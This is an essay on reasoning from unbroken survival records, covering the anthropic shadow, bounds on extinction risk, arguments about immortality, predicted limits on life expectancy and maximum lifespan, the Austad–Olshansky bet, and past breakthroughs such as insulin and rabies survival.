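We have never seen a technological civilisation run its course, so we have no record from which to estimate how long one typically lasts. The doomsday argument relies instead on our position in the birth order alone, so its result depends heavily on the choice of prior, the unit of counting and the self-indication assumption. These choices make little difference to estimates of an ordinary person's life expectancy, because the mortality data outweigh them.

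The record of completed lives shows what is typical only of people who have already died. If most humans are yet to be born and will live for a thousand years, the typical human will live much longer than anyone has so far.

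## What survivors can learn from having survived

Everyone who studies the record of deaths is still alive, but this doesn't distort the record, because other people's deaths leave witnesses. Relatives bury the dead and registrars write down their ages, so a demographer can count deaths at age 80 without having lived that long.

A 40-year-old has woken up on about 14,600 mornings, but could never have woken up to find that they had died. Likewise, no human could ever observe that humanity had gone extinct. Both survival records may therefore be distorted by a selection effect, which arises because only some outcomes leave anyone able to observe them.

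A person can use data on other people's deaths to estimate their own risk of dying, instead of relying on the fact that they have survived so far. Humanity has no comparable data, and researchers disagree about how reassuring its long survival should be.

### The anthropic shadow

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, modelled the problem with a single disaster, such as a supervolcano eruption. The disaster strikes during some period with probability P, and if it does, observers exist afterwards with probability Q.

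Among 1,000 planets like Earth, a disaster with a 50% chance of striking each planet (P) would hit about 500. If observers have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q), they would remain on about 50 of those planets, as well as on the 500 that escaped. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or 9%, would have traces of a disaster. The general formula for this share is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Observers who took 9% as the risk of disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

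The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. In this table the true risk is always 50%:

| Chance of surviving the disaster | Share of surviving planets with traces of it | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | None |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 times |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 times |
| 0 | 0 | No limit |

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. They concluded that people should have "no confidence" in an estimate based on how often an event happened in the past if that event would certainly have wiped them out. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the past million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look. When they plotted known craters by size and age, large, recent ones were missing.

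The lack of recent large craters is weak evidence of an anthropic shadow, because the largest craters should mostly be old even without one. If asteroids of a certain size hit Earth once every 100 million years on average, there is a 99% chance that none has hit in the past million.

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the bias affects estimates of how often a hazard occurs when that hazard could have destroyed our ancestors and the evidence comes mainly from traces on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth can reduce the bias. For instance, astronomers can count the asteroids that now cross Earth's orbit, and that count does not depend on what has already hit us.

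### Evidence from other planets

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence of this kind about disasters that would destroy a whole planet. Some people had feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally, and Earth has survived them. Tegmark and Bostrom thought Earth's survival could not show that the collisions were safe, because observers only find themselves on planets that have survived.

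*Everyone Before Us Has Died* first considers the other planets. If Mars had become a black hole a billion years ago, people could still have evolved on Earth, and astronomers would detect its mass from its gravitational pull on its neighbours. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole in 4.6 billion years.

This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used Earth's age. If such events were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. For example, if an event sterilised each region once every billion years on average, a planet that formed four billion years before Earth would be about 55 times as likely as Earth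 to last until observers evolved.

Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with a model of when habitable planets form and concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising events happen no more than about once every billion years. The argument treats us as typical observers, much as the self-sampling assumption does.

The bound also applies to colliders. Natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as artificial ones, so the risk from colliders is below one in a trillion per year.

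### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, first took humanity's survival at face value, then tested the result for bias. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%. They therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit on the natural annual risk and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one.

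| Record of survival | Likely limit per year | Almost certain limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (older Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row should carry less weight because it treats the survival of one branch of the genus as the survival of a single species, even though the other branches died out. But the fossils of those other species suggest a similar figure. These species lasted a median of about 620,000 years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 890,000 a year if the risk was constant.

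Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that humans might need a long time to become "observers", people who can date fossils and study their own past. All observers would then find a long run of survival behind them, however dangerous the world was. They modelled this change in four ways: as a single event with a constant chance each year, a single event that grows more likely with time, a series of steps, and a fixed waiting time.

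If the chance of extinction is constant over time, the bias is small. At worst, it weakens the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because the few humans who became observers in a very dangerous world would have done so unusually quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, they would find about 1,000 years of history behind them, not 200,000.

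A fixed waiting time gives a different result. If producing observers always takes 200,000 years, every observer will find that their species has survived at least that long, so this survival is no evidence of safety. A long series of steps comes close to a fixed waiting time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such models implausible because human development has varied so much. For example, modern behaviour, such as making art and advanced tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of it in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago.

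They also compared their limits with evidence that is less exposed to the bias. Even a high estimate of the extinction rate for mammals, 1.8 per million species-years, is equivalent to only 1 in 560,000 a year. The worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, seems to have been less deadly than the one in Ćirković's example, which humans had a 10% chance of surviving. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after Toba. Most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time, which would be surprising if our survival had been a fluke.

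### Survival as ordinary evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that nobody needs to correct for the shadow, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence.

A common illustration of selection effects is a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, but this gives her no evidence about small ones. Thomas then supposes she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. In that case, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught any.

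Survival can be evidence about its cause. *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality* discusses an example from John Leslie in which fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has an excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

Thomas's main argument concerns a man called Jack, whose planet has occasional eruptions, each with a 90% chance of ending all life. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and Jack starts out thinking these equally likely. He finds that life has lasted 11 periods with a single eruption. His evidence has two parts:

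- Life lasts 11 periods 39% of the time at the lower rate, but only 0.14% of the time at the higher one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Where life does last, a record of exactly one eruption is more common at the higher rate (39% against 10%). This favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.

The two parts of the evidence together favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. Someone who tossed a coin 11 times and got one head would reach the same odds about the coin. Ćirković gets a factor of 5.5 by considering only the second part, which Thomas calls a form of base-rate neglect.

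A defender of the shadow could object that Jack isn't entitled to the first part, since he could not have found that life had ended. Thomas answers by introducing Jill, who lives on Mars and studies Earth. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can plainly count its survival as evidence. Jack and Jill know the same history and the same odds. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

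Thomas admits that one step is controversial. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, and on some theories of typicality this changes what even Jill should infer. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule of matching beliefs to known chances. This seems reasonable, because otherwise we could not estimate a coin's bias without first asking how its tosses affect the world's population.

If Thomas is right, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need their correction. They took it for granted that humans would become observers before dying out, but the fact that humans did so is itself evidence of low risk. Once we count that evidence, the original limits return, even with a fixed waiting time. Thomas's method also raises Tegmark and Bostrom's lower limit on the average time between sterilising events from 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion, at 95% confidence.

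For most of these limits, the dispute changes the answer by less than a factor of two. The disagreement is much greater over hazards nobody could survive, where Ćirković and colleagues would give the historical record no weight and Thomas would give it full weight.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Thomas, but later papers address the same question. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) also plays down the role of observers, arguing that the same selection problems arise whenever someone might have sampled a set of things unevenly. Brewer and colleagues propose using all of a person's evidence while allowing that it could have been different, which would seem to let survival count as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) identifies the central disagreement as whether the existence of life is evidence or something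 to assume from the start. Its own argument that life favours theories with many actual histories works only if life's existence is evidence.

### Technologies younger than a century

All these limits apply to natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict theirs to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, and Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that only new technology makes possible. Colliders are an exception because similar particle collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years, but nuclear war has no such natural precedent.

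Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if we follow Thomas and take our survival at face value, it rules out very little. If the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war had been 2.8%, we would still have had a 10% chance of surviving this long, and 10% is the threshold used to set the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year on natural risk. A yearly risk of 2.8% would make extinction 94% likely within a century, compared with about 0.1% for natural risk at its limit.

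Other evidence suggests that human-made risks are larger than natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If such a war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on the annual natural risk. Kennedy's estimate and the 1 in 1,000 figure are both guesses, but humanity's survival through 200,000 years without nuclear weapons cannot show that they are too high.

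Technology can also make old hazards worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if the anthropic shadow is real, a natural catastrophe such as runaway global warming may be long overdue, so a small human action could set it off. By Thomas's argument, however, a long period without such a catastrophe would be evidence that none is due.

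### Huemer's argument that people live more than once

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality* that if the past is infinite, being alive now proves that people can live more than once.

Suppose instead that each person can live only once, and that you had a 1% chance of being born in the present century. Huemer sees no reason why any earlier century should have been less likely, so each of them also gets at least 1%. Over 200 centuries the chances add up to at least 200%, which is impossible. A smaller chance would also add up to more than 100% over a long enough period, so with an infinite past the chance has to be zero. But you are alive, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Huemer concludes that if the past is infinite, people can live again.

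Huemer adds that in an infinite future, particles will eventually come together to form someone as similar to you as you like. On some theories of personal identity, that person would be you. Death would then not be permanent, but each of these lives would still end in death, so Huemer's "immortality" is compatible with the record of deaths.

One objection is that the past may be finite, as the standard Big Bang theory implies. Huemer replies that several cosmological models have an infinite past, but this shows only that his premise of an infinite past could be true.

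Huemer expects most suspicion to fall on the zero probability. Infinitely many centuries can't all have the same positive chance of containing your birth, and if each has zero chance, the usual rules of probability imply that you would never be born. Täljedal (2020), in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality*, objects that Huemer treats an infinitely small chance as if it were zero. This objection alone does little to weaken Huemer's argument, because an infinitely small chance would still count overwhelmingly against the theory that people live once, provided the rival theory made your present life reasonably likely.

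A better objection, from Jäger's *Immortal Beauty* (2021), is that Huemer leaves out part of the evidence. A lottery, for example, might have 100 tickets and either one winner or ten. The organiser picks a winning ticket at random and announces that it is number 34. Ticket 34 is ten times as likely to win if there are ten winners, but a winning ticket is then only one-tenth as likely to be the one announced. The two effects cancel, so the announcement is not evidence for either number of winners.

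The same is true of lives. In a universe that lasts 100 centuries, you are ten times as likely to be alive in this particular century if you have ten lives instead of one. But you have also learned that this century is the present one, and with ten lives you could have found yourself in any of nine others, so the effects again cancel. In an infinite universe, the full evidence has probability zero on both theories, so it favours neither.

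*Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality* objects instead that the sentence "I exist now" is true whenever anyone says it, so it cannot favour one theory of persons over another. Huemer answers this type of objection by arguing that your existence is evidence that your parents were fertile. The paper replies that your parents' fertility is a fact about your own situation, and that everyone able to wonder about it had fertile parents. A theory of persons, by contrast, is a general claim that is true or false for everybody. The prisoner who survives the firing squad does have evidence of a plot, but that evidence includes the fifty shots as well as the prisoner's existence.

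Jäger thinks that existence could be evidence of reincarnation in special circumstances. He starts from a puzzle in which Sleeping Beauty is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and her memory of the first waking is erased before the second. Many philosophers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of one-third, because tails produces twice as many wakings. Jäger replaces the wakings with lives. If heads gives Beauty one life and tails gives her infinitely many, then by the same reasoning she should be certain that the coin landed tails.

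She would be just as certain if the coin had been heavily biased towards heads, as long as tails was possible. This resembles the presumptuous philosopher's confidence in the theory with more observers, so anyone who finds that confidence absurd has a reason to doubt the one-third answer too.

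## Whether predicted limits on human life have held

Researchers have been predicting limits on human life for about a century. Most of the predicted limits were on life expectancy, and countries kept exceeding them. The greatest recorded age, however, has not increased since Jeanne Calment died in 1997.

### Ceilings on life expectancy

In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at an American insurance company, estimated that the highest life expectancy humans could ever reach was just under 65. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020) points out that women in New Zealand had already passed 65, although that figure left out the Maori population.

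Other demographers proposed higher ceilings. In 1947, Whelpton and colleagues predicted that life expectancy for white men born in the United States would be at most 72.1 years by 2000. Life expectancy for white American men that year was almost 75.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, compared predicted limits on life expectancy with the highest female life expectancy in any country each year. That record rose by about three months a year, from about 45 years in 1840 to about 85 in 2000. On average, it passed a predicted limit within five years of the limit's publication.

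Many experts had expected the rise in life expectancy to slow because it came from preventing child deaths, and little more can be gained once few children die. Oeppen and Vaupel, in a longer version of their argument published in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006), agree that this explains most of the rise before 1950. After that, most of it came from older people living longer. In 1950, a Japanese woman of 65 could expect to live another 13 years. Half a century later, she could expect another 22, and her chance of reaching 100 had risen from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

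Oeppen and Vaupel thought forecasters should simply extend the linear trend in record life expectancy. The record would then reach 100 years in the 2060s, which they described as "far from immortality".

Rejecting a new limit on human life because all the earlier ones failed is also arguing from an unbroken record. In Discover's *Staying Alive*, Vaupel places the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, who had proposed a limit of his own, in "a sorry saga of distinguished people" who announced a maximum and soon saw someone exceed it. Olshansky objects to this reasoning, replying that "purely mathematical extrapolation of a biological phenomenon is inherently dangerous".

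### Why the line was straight

The demographer Ronald Lee, in another chapter of the Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume, found that record life expectancy had risen less steadily than it looked. The record for women rose by 0.24 years per year from 1840 to 1900, 0.27 from 1900 to 1950, and 0.23 from 1950 to 2000. For men, the pace fell to 0.15 in the last period.

Lee also calculated that if Sweden's death rate at each age had fallen by a constant percentage every year, life expectancy would have risen quickly at first and then more slowly. Actual life expectancy kept rising at the same pace because death rates among older people began to fall faster just as deaths among the young became too rare to affect it much. Lee could not explain why this happened, so he saw no reason to expect the trend either to continue or to end.

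Olshansky argues that growth in life expectancy will slow because saving an old person's life adds less to the average than saving an infant's. If life expectancy is 80, preventing one infant death in every 100 births adds about 0.8 years to the average. Saving one person in 100 at age 85, when they might live another six years, adds only 0.06 years.

Few child deaths are left to prevent, so further gains in life expectancy have to come from lower death rates among adults. Under the Gompertz law, halving the death rate at every adult age adds about eight years of life. Life expectancy can therefore keep rising by three months a year only if adult death rates halve every 32 years, a fall of about 2% a year.

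Since then, some forecasts have proved too low and others too high. In 1997 Japan's official forecasters expected life expectancy for men and women together to reach 82.95 years in 2050, but Japan passed that figure in the 2010s. Japanese women, who held the record at about 84.6 years in 2000, had reached only about 87.1 by 2024, whereas a gain of three months a year would have taken them past 90.

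### The slowdown

Olshansky predicted in 1990 that life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85. Life expectancy has passed 85 for Japanese women but is about 84 for the Japanese population as a whole.

He and his colleagues returned to the question in 2024, using data from 1990 to 2019. They studied the eight countries where people lived longest (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain), along with Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, and American life expectancy fell for a time. The researchers also measured how widely ages at death were spread. The website Peter Attia MD explains that the spread narrowed while the maximum age did not change, so people are increasingly dying at similar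 ages.

The study also estimated how many children born in 2019 will live to 100. The first and third rows below come from Scientific American, and the second comes from WISH-TV's *Most of today's children are unlikely to live to 100, study says*. The ceiling comes from the study's abstract, which the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR, 2024) reproduces.

| Population | Girls who reach 100 | Boys who reach 100 |
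|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| All ten populations | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Hong Kong | 12.8% | 4.4% |
| Proposed ceiling | 15% | 5% |

These figures are far below the estimate of Oeppen and Vaupel, who suggested that half the girls then being born in countries such as France and Japan might reach 100. But Hong Kong is already close to the new limit, so this limit could also be broken within a few years.

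The abstract calls radical life extension implausible in this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed", a condition that Dublin's successors rarely stated so clearly. Olshansky and his colleagues use "radical" to mean that life expectancy keeps rising by about three years per decade, a much weaker claim than that people will live for centuries. They calculated that such gains would eventually require 6% of Japanese women to live to 150 and about a fifth to pass 120. They hoped readers would find this ridiculous, and it is if people go on ageing as they do now. A reader who expects a treatment for ageing has no reason to agree.

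Life expectancy can rise more slowly without real people gaining fewer years. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) points out that the usual measure describes imaginary people who face a single year's death rates throughout their lives. An epidemic lowers this measure sharply for a year or two, even if most people alive at the time go on to live longer than their parents.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) avoided this problem by following people born in the same year across 23 rich countries. In the country where people lived longest, each cohort born between 1900 and 1938 lived about 0.46 years longer than the one before. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

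Many people born after 1938 are still alive, so their mortality records are incomplete. Andrade and colleagues used six forecasting methods to estimate the missing years for everyone born up to 2000. With all six methods, life expectancy rose more slowly than it had for earlier cohorts. In the leading countries it rose by 0.22 to 0.29 years per cohort, a slowdown of 37% to 52%. In the median country the slowdown was 44% to 58%. None of these cohorts was forecast to live to 100 on average.

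The methods may be too pessimistic, as the old ceilings were. Andrade and colleagues tested this by forecasting how long people born between 1919 and 1938 would live, as if the outcomes were unknown. Some methods did underestimate how long those people lived. The widely used Lee–Carter method was off by 2.4 years on average, close to the three-year gap between its later forecasts and the old trend. A newer method was off by only 0.4 years and still forecast a gap of 2.8 years.

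The best evidence for the slowdown does not depend on forecasts. In Switzerland, smaller improvements in survival before age five accounted for over half of the slowdown, and those before age 20 accounted for 70%. Everyone in the study had already passed those ages. Even when Andrade and colleagues doubled the future improvements in their Swiss forecast, each cohort gained only 0.32 years, compared with 0.52 in the early twentieth century.

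### The leading regions

National averages can slow down because some places are falling behind, even if the healthiest places are still improving. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, looked for this in 450 regions of 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. The table gives the number of days that life expectancy rose per year:

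| Regions | Men, 1990s | Men, 2010s | Women, 1990s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest region each year | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| All regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

In the 1990s the regions with the lowest life expectancy were catching up quickly. By the 2010s their gains had fallen by more than half, and they were no longer catching up. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown to deaths between ages 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. They conclude that life expectancy can still rise, since it kept rising where it was highest.

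This is good evidence that Western Europe as a whole has not reached a biological limit. People in much of Germany could live several years longer without exceeding the life expectancy of northern Italy or Spain. It is weaker evidence that Oeppen and Vaupel's trend has continued. The record life expectancy they tracked rose by about 90 days a year for women, while women in the highest European regions gained only about 50. The highest region also changed over time, from parts of Spain to the Swiss canton of Zug and then part of inner London for men, and a region can raise its average by attracting healthier residents.

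### The greatest age on record

In 2016 a team led by the geneticist Jan Vijg concluded that humans had probably already reached their maximum lifespan, which it put at 115, according to Montefiore Einstein's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016). Calment had already lived seven years past that age, so the limit allowed for outliers. Several people have passed 115 since, including Kane Tanaka of Japan, who died in 2022 at 119, and Ethel Caterham, who is now 117.

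Calment's record has stood for 29 years. In *Human lifespan records are not remarkable but their durations are*, Medford and Vaupel (2019) used data on 1,943 people who had died at 110 or older between 1899 and 2014 to work out how long such a record should last.

The number of people dying at these ages grew by about 6.8% a year. If growth is steady at that rate, the latest year always accounts for about 6.3% of all such deaths so far. If everyone in the group is equally likely to hold the record, each new year has a 6.3% chance of breaking it. Had the number of deaths stayed the same every year, records would have become steadily rarer, because each new year would have had to beat a longer history.

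By this reckoning there was nothing surprising about someone setting a record when Calment did, but it is surprising that her record has lasted. It had a 25% chance of surviving for the 21 years up to the time of the study, and the same calculation gives about 15% for 29 years. Medford and Vaupel put its chance of surviving until 2050 at almost one in five. (A constant 6.3% would make it closer to one in eight.)

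Caterham cannot break the record before February 2032, and no one else can break it sooner unless someone verifies the age of an older person. If her risk of dying each year is one half, her chance of living that long is about 3%.

A few researchers doubt Calment's age, but leaving her out does not make the maximum rise much faster. Tanaka would then hold the record, having lived ten days longer than the previous holder, Sarah Knauss, who died in 1999.

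In *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, Pearce and Raftery (2021) expect the record for the longest human life to be broken this century. They found that people over 110 have about a 48% chance of surviving each further year, whatever their age, sex or country. They combined this with forecasts of how many people in 13 countries will reach 110. Because about half of people over 110 die each year, doubling the number who reach that age raises the likely maximum by only about a year.

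| Greatest age at death by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above Calment's record | Over 99% |
| At least 126 | 89% |
| At least 128 | 44% |
| At least 130 | 13% |

These forecasts don't depend on a new treatment for ageing, only on there being more very old people. They also assume that the death rate stays level after 110, which the data support up to about 113. Too few people have lived beyond that age to be sure.

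Someone will probably live past 122 eventually, but the prediction that no one will live much past it still looks fairly sound. If the annual risk of death at extreme ages stays at about one half, the chance of anyone reaching 150 by the end of the century is roughly one in ten million or less.

### The wager on a 150-year-old

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad told a reporter that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. His friend Olshansky called to ask whether he meant it, and they agreed to bet. Each put $150 into an investment fund. Austad's heirs will collect if anyone born before 2001 reaches 150 by 2150; otherwise, Olshansky's will. The 150-year-old must have reliable proof of age and, according to McCann's *Wanna Bet?*, a sound mind.

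They doubled their stakes in 2016, according to a *Nature* passage quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* (2016). By then the original $300 had grown to $1,275. At that rate the fund could be worth more than $200 million on 1 January 2150, when three scientists will name the winner.

Neither man in the bet thinks human life has a fixed limit. Olshansky told Discover that no biological clock sets the time of death, and that someone might live to 130. He doubted that anyone would reach 150 because he knew of no treatment that could repeat the gains of the twentieth century. He also thought that obesity and new infectious diseases would make reaching that age harder.

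Austad relied on research in animals. Experimenters had made mice live up to 40% longer by feeding them less, and a mutation in one gene had lengthened the lives of roundworms about sevenfold. He had also studied opossums on an island with almost no predators. They aged more slowly than opossums on the mainland, and the longest-lived survived 50% longer. He could not believe that a century of research would produce nothing similar for people.

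Both men have the same mortality data, and they could agree on every forecast in Pearce and Raftery's table. They disagree about whether anyone will develop a treatment for ageing in time, and how well it will work. The death rates used earlier for the Gompertz law show how much it would have to do. Someone born in 2000 will turn 50 in 2050 and could win the bet for Austad. If a treatment begins to work in that year, their chance of reaching 150 is:

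| Effect of the treatment from age 50 | Chance of reaching 150 |
|---|---|
| Ageing continues as now | Practically 0 |
| Ageing is a quarter slower | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Ageing is half as fast | About 1 in 800 |
| Ageing stops | 69% |

Here "half as fast" means that the hazard takes 16 years to double instead of eight. If a few million people received a treatment that did this, at least one would almost certainly reach 150, though most would die long before that age. A drug that slowed ageing by a quarter would be the greatest medical advance in history, but Olshansky's heirs would still win the bet.

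A treatment that stopped ageing could also come much later. If it arrived in 2090 and kept people who were then 90 at today's death rate for that age, about 1 in 1,800 of them would reach 150. Austad therefore has about six more decades for a very good treatment to appear, but much less time for a moderately good one.

### Treatments for ageing in 2026

According to Fight Aging!, when Austad doubled his stake he pointed to rapamycin, which lengthens the lives of animals, and to a planned trial of whether the diabetes drug metformin slows ageing in people. No trial has yet shown that any treatment lengthens human life by slowing ageing.

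The most ambitious approach to reach patients so far is cellular reprogramming, which aims to return old cells to a younger state. In June, Ledford's *World-first* (2026) reported that doctors had treated the first participant in a trial of ER-100, a gene therapy for the eye. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes a doctor in California injecting it into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

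Its co-inventor, the biologist David Sinclair, thinks that cells age largely because they lose track of which genes to use. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, but a body full of stem cells could not function. Griffin (2026) explains in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* that Sinclair's laboratory dropped the gene most closely linked to cancer and used the other three for a short time, so that a nerve cell would become younger but remain a nerve cell. The method restored vision in mice and then in nonhuman primates. Nobody has yet shown that it works in people, and success in one eye would not show that it can lengthen life.

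Other researchers are looking for signs of slower ageing in trials of ordinary drugs. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins, gave younger readings. But a drug that heals someone's lungs could change those proteins without slowing ageing anywhere else. A trial in people without the disease would help separate the two effects, but researchers would still have to find out whether people with younger readings live longer.

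Past death rates can't show whether treatments like these will work. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, agrees with Olshansky that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019. But he adds in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that nobody was using a treatment designed to slow it. The data therefore include no test of such a treatment. Dublin's data had a similar gap, since they covered Americans but not New Zealanders.

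Records of past deaths are much better evidence about how long people will live without a treatment that slows ageing than with one. Curing diseases one at a time has limited effects, because people who survive one disease of old age soon get another. According to Richard Miller, a biologist quoted by Discover, Olshansky's research shows that the average 50-year-old woman would live to 95 if doctors could cure cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes. Miller adds that studies of rodents suggest she would live to 115 if a treatment slowed her ageing.

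De Grey calculates that death rates would have to fall by about 10% a year for people's remaining life expectancy to grow as they get older. Continuing the straight-line rise in record life expectancy that Oeppen and Vaupel described would require a fall of only about 2% a year, and even the longest-lived countries have recently fallen behind that line.

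## How unbroken records have been broken

No treatment has yet stopped ageing in people, so a forecaster cannot look up how often such treatments succeed. But there have been other things that nobody had ever done or survived. Some of those records were later broken, and others still stand. If the evidence people had at the time pointed to the right outcome, the same kind of evidence may help forecast whether a treatment will stop ageing.

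Three signs seem worth checking: an example that already exists in nature, a known mechanism, and partial successes.

### Type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, a hormone the body needs to use sugar. Before 1922 almost every child who developed it died within a few years. Figures from the clinic of Elliott Joslin, a diabetes specialist in Boston, give the average number of years that patients could expect to live after diagnosis:

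| Age at diagnosis | Around 1900 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 years | 45 years |
| 30 | 4.1 years | 30.5 years |
| 50 | 8 years | 16 years |

The older patients gained less partly because many of them had type 2 diabetes, which kills more slowly.

In January 1922 doctors in Toronto injected a 14-year-old diabetic, Leonard Thompson, with an extract of animal pancreas. It did little good, but twelve days later they tried a purer version, and his blood sugar fell almost to normal. He lived another 13 years. Elizabeth Hughes, who weighed about 45 pounds when she started insulin that August, lived to 73.

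Anyone who had followed the research had good reason to expect something like this. Healthy people's bodies already did what a diabetic's could not. In 1889 Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering removed a dog's pancreas and found that the dog became diabetic, which suggested that the pancreas supplied something the body needed. Georg Zuelzer, a doctor in Berlin, gave pancreatic extracts to patients in the 1900s. Some improved briefly, but the side effects forced him to stop. In 1919 Israel Kleiner reported lowering the blood sugar of diabetic dogs with another extract.

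Before insulin, another gland extract had already proved successful. In 1891 George Murray injected a woman who had an underactive thyroid with an extract of sheep thyroid, and with continued treatment she lived another 28 years. A sceptic who relied on reference classes could have grouped insulin with Brown-Séquard's testicular fluid, since both were gland extracts, but that class also included Murray's treatment. Doctors already knew that people became ill when they lost their thyroid, just as dogs did without a pancreas, whereas Brown-Séquard's claim rested on much weaker evidence.

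### Rabies

Rabies is a viral disease that animals usually pass on by biting. Since 1885 doctors have been able to prevent it by vaccinating people soon after a bite, but the vaccine does not work once symptoms begin. By 2004 the only people known to have survived symptomatic rabies were a handful who had received some vaccine before they fell ill.

In September 2004, a bat bit Jeanna Giese, a 15-year-old in Wisconsin. She did not see a doctor until she fell ill about a month later. Rodney Willoughby, who treated her, had read that the brains of people who died of rabies often showed surprisingly little damage. He reasoned that the virus might kill by disrupting brain activity, and that suppressing this activity might keep a patient alive long enough for the immune system to clear the infection. His team put her into a coma and gave her antiviral drugs. She went home on 1 January 2005 and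 later graduated from college.

Hardly anyone could have predicted this. The vaccinated survivors had shown that a person could recover, but Willoughby was guessing at the mechanism, and nobody had tried the treatment on an animal first.

Doctors have also reported dozens of patients who died after receiving some version of the treatment and only a few who lived, some of whom had been vaccinated. Critics such as the neurologist Alan Jackson think doctors should abandon it. Giese already had antibodies when she reached the hospital, and her doctors never found the virus itself, so she may have survived because of an unusually strong immune response or a weak strain.

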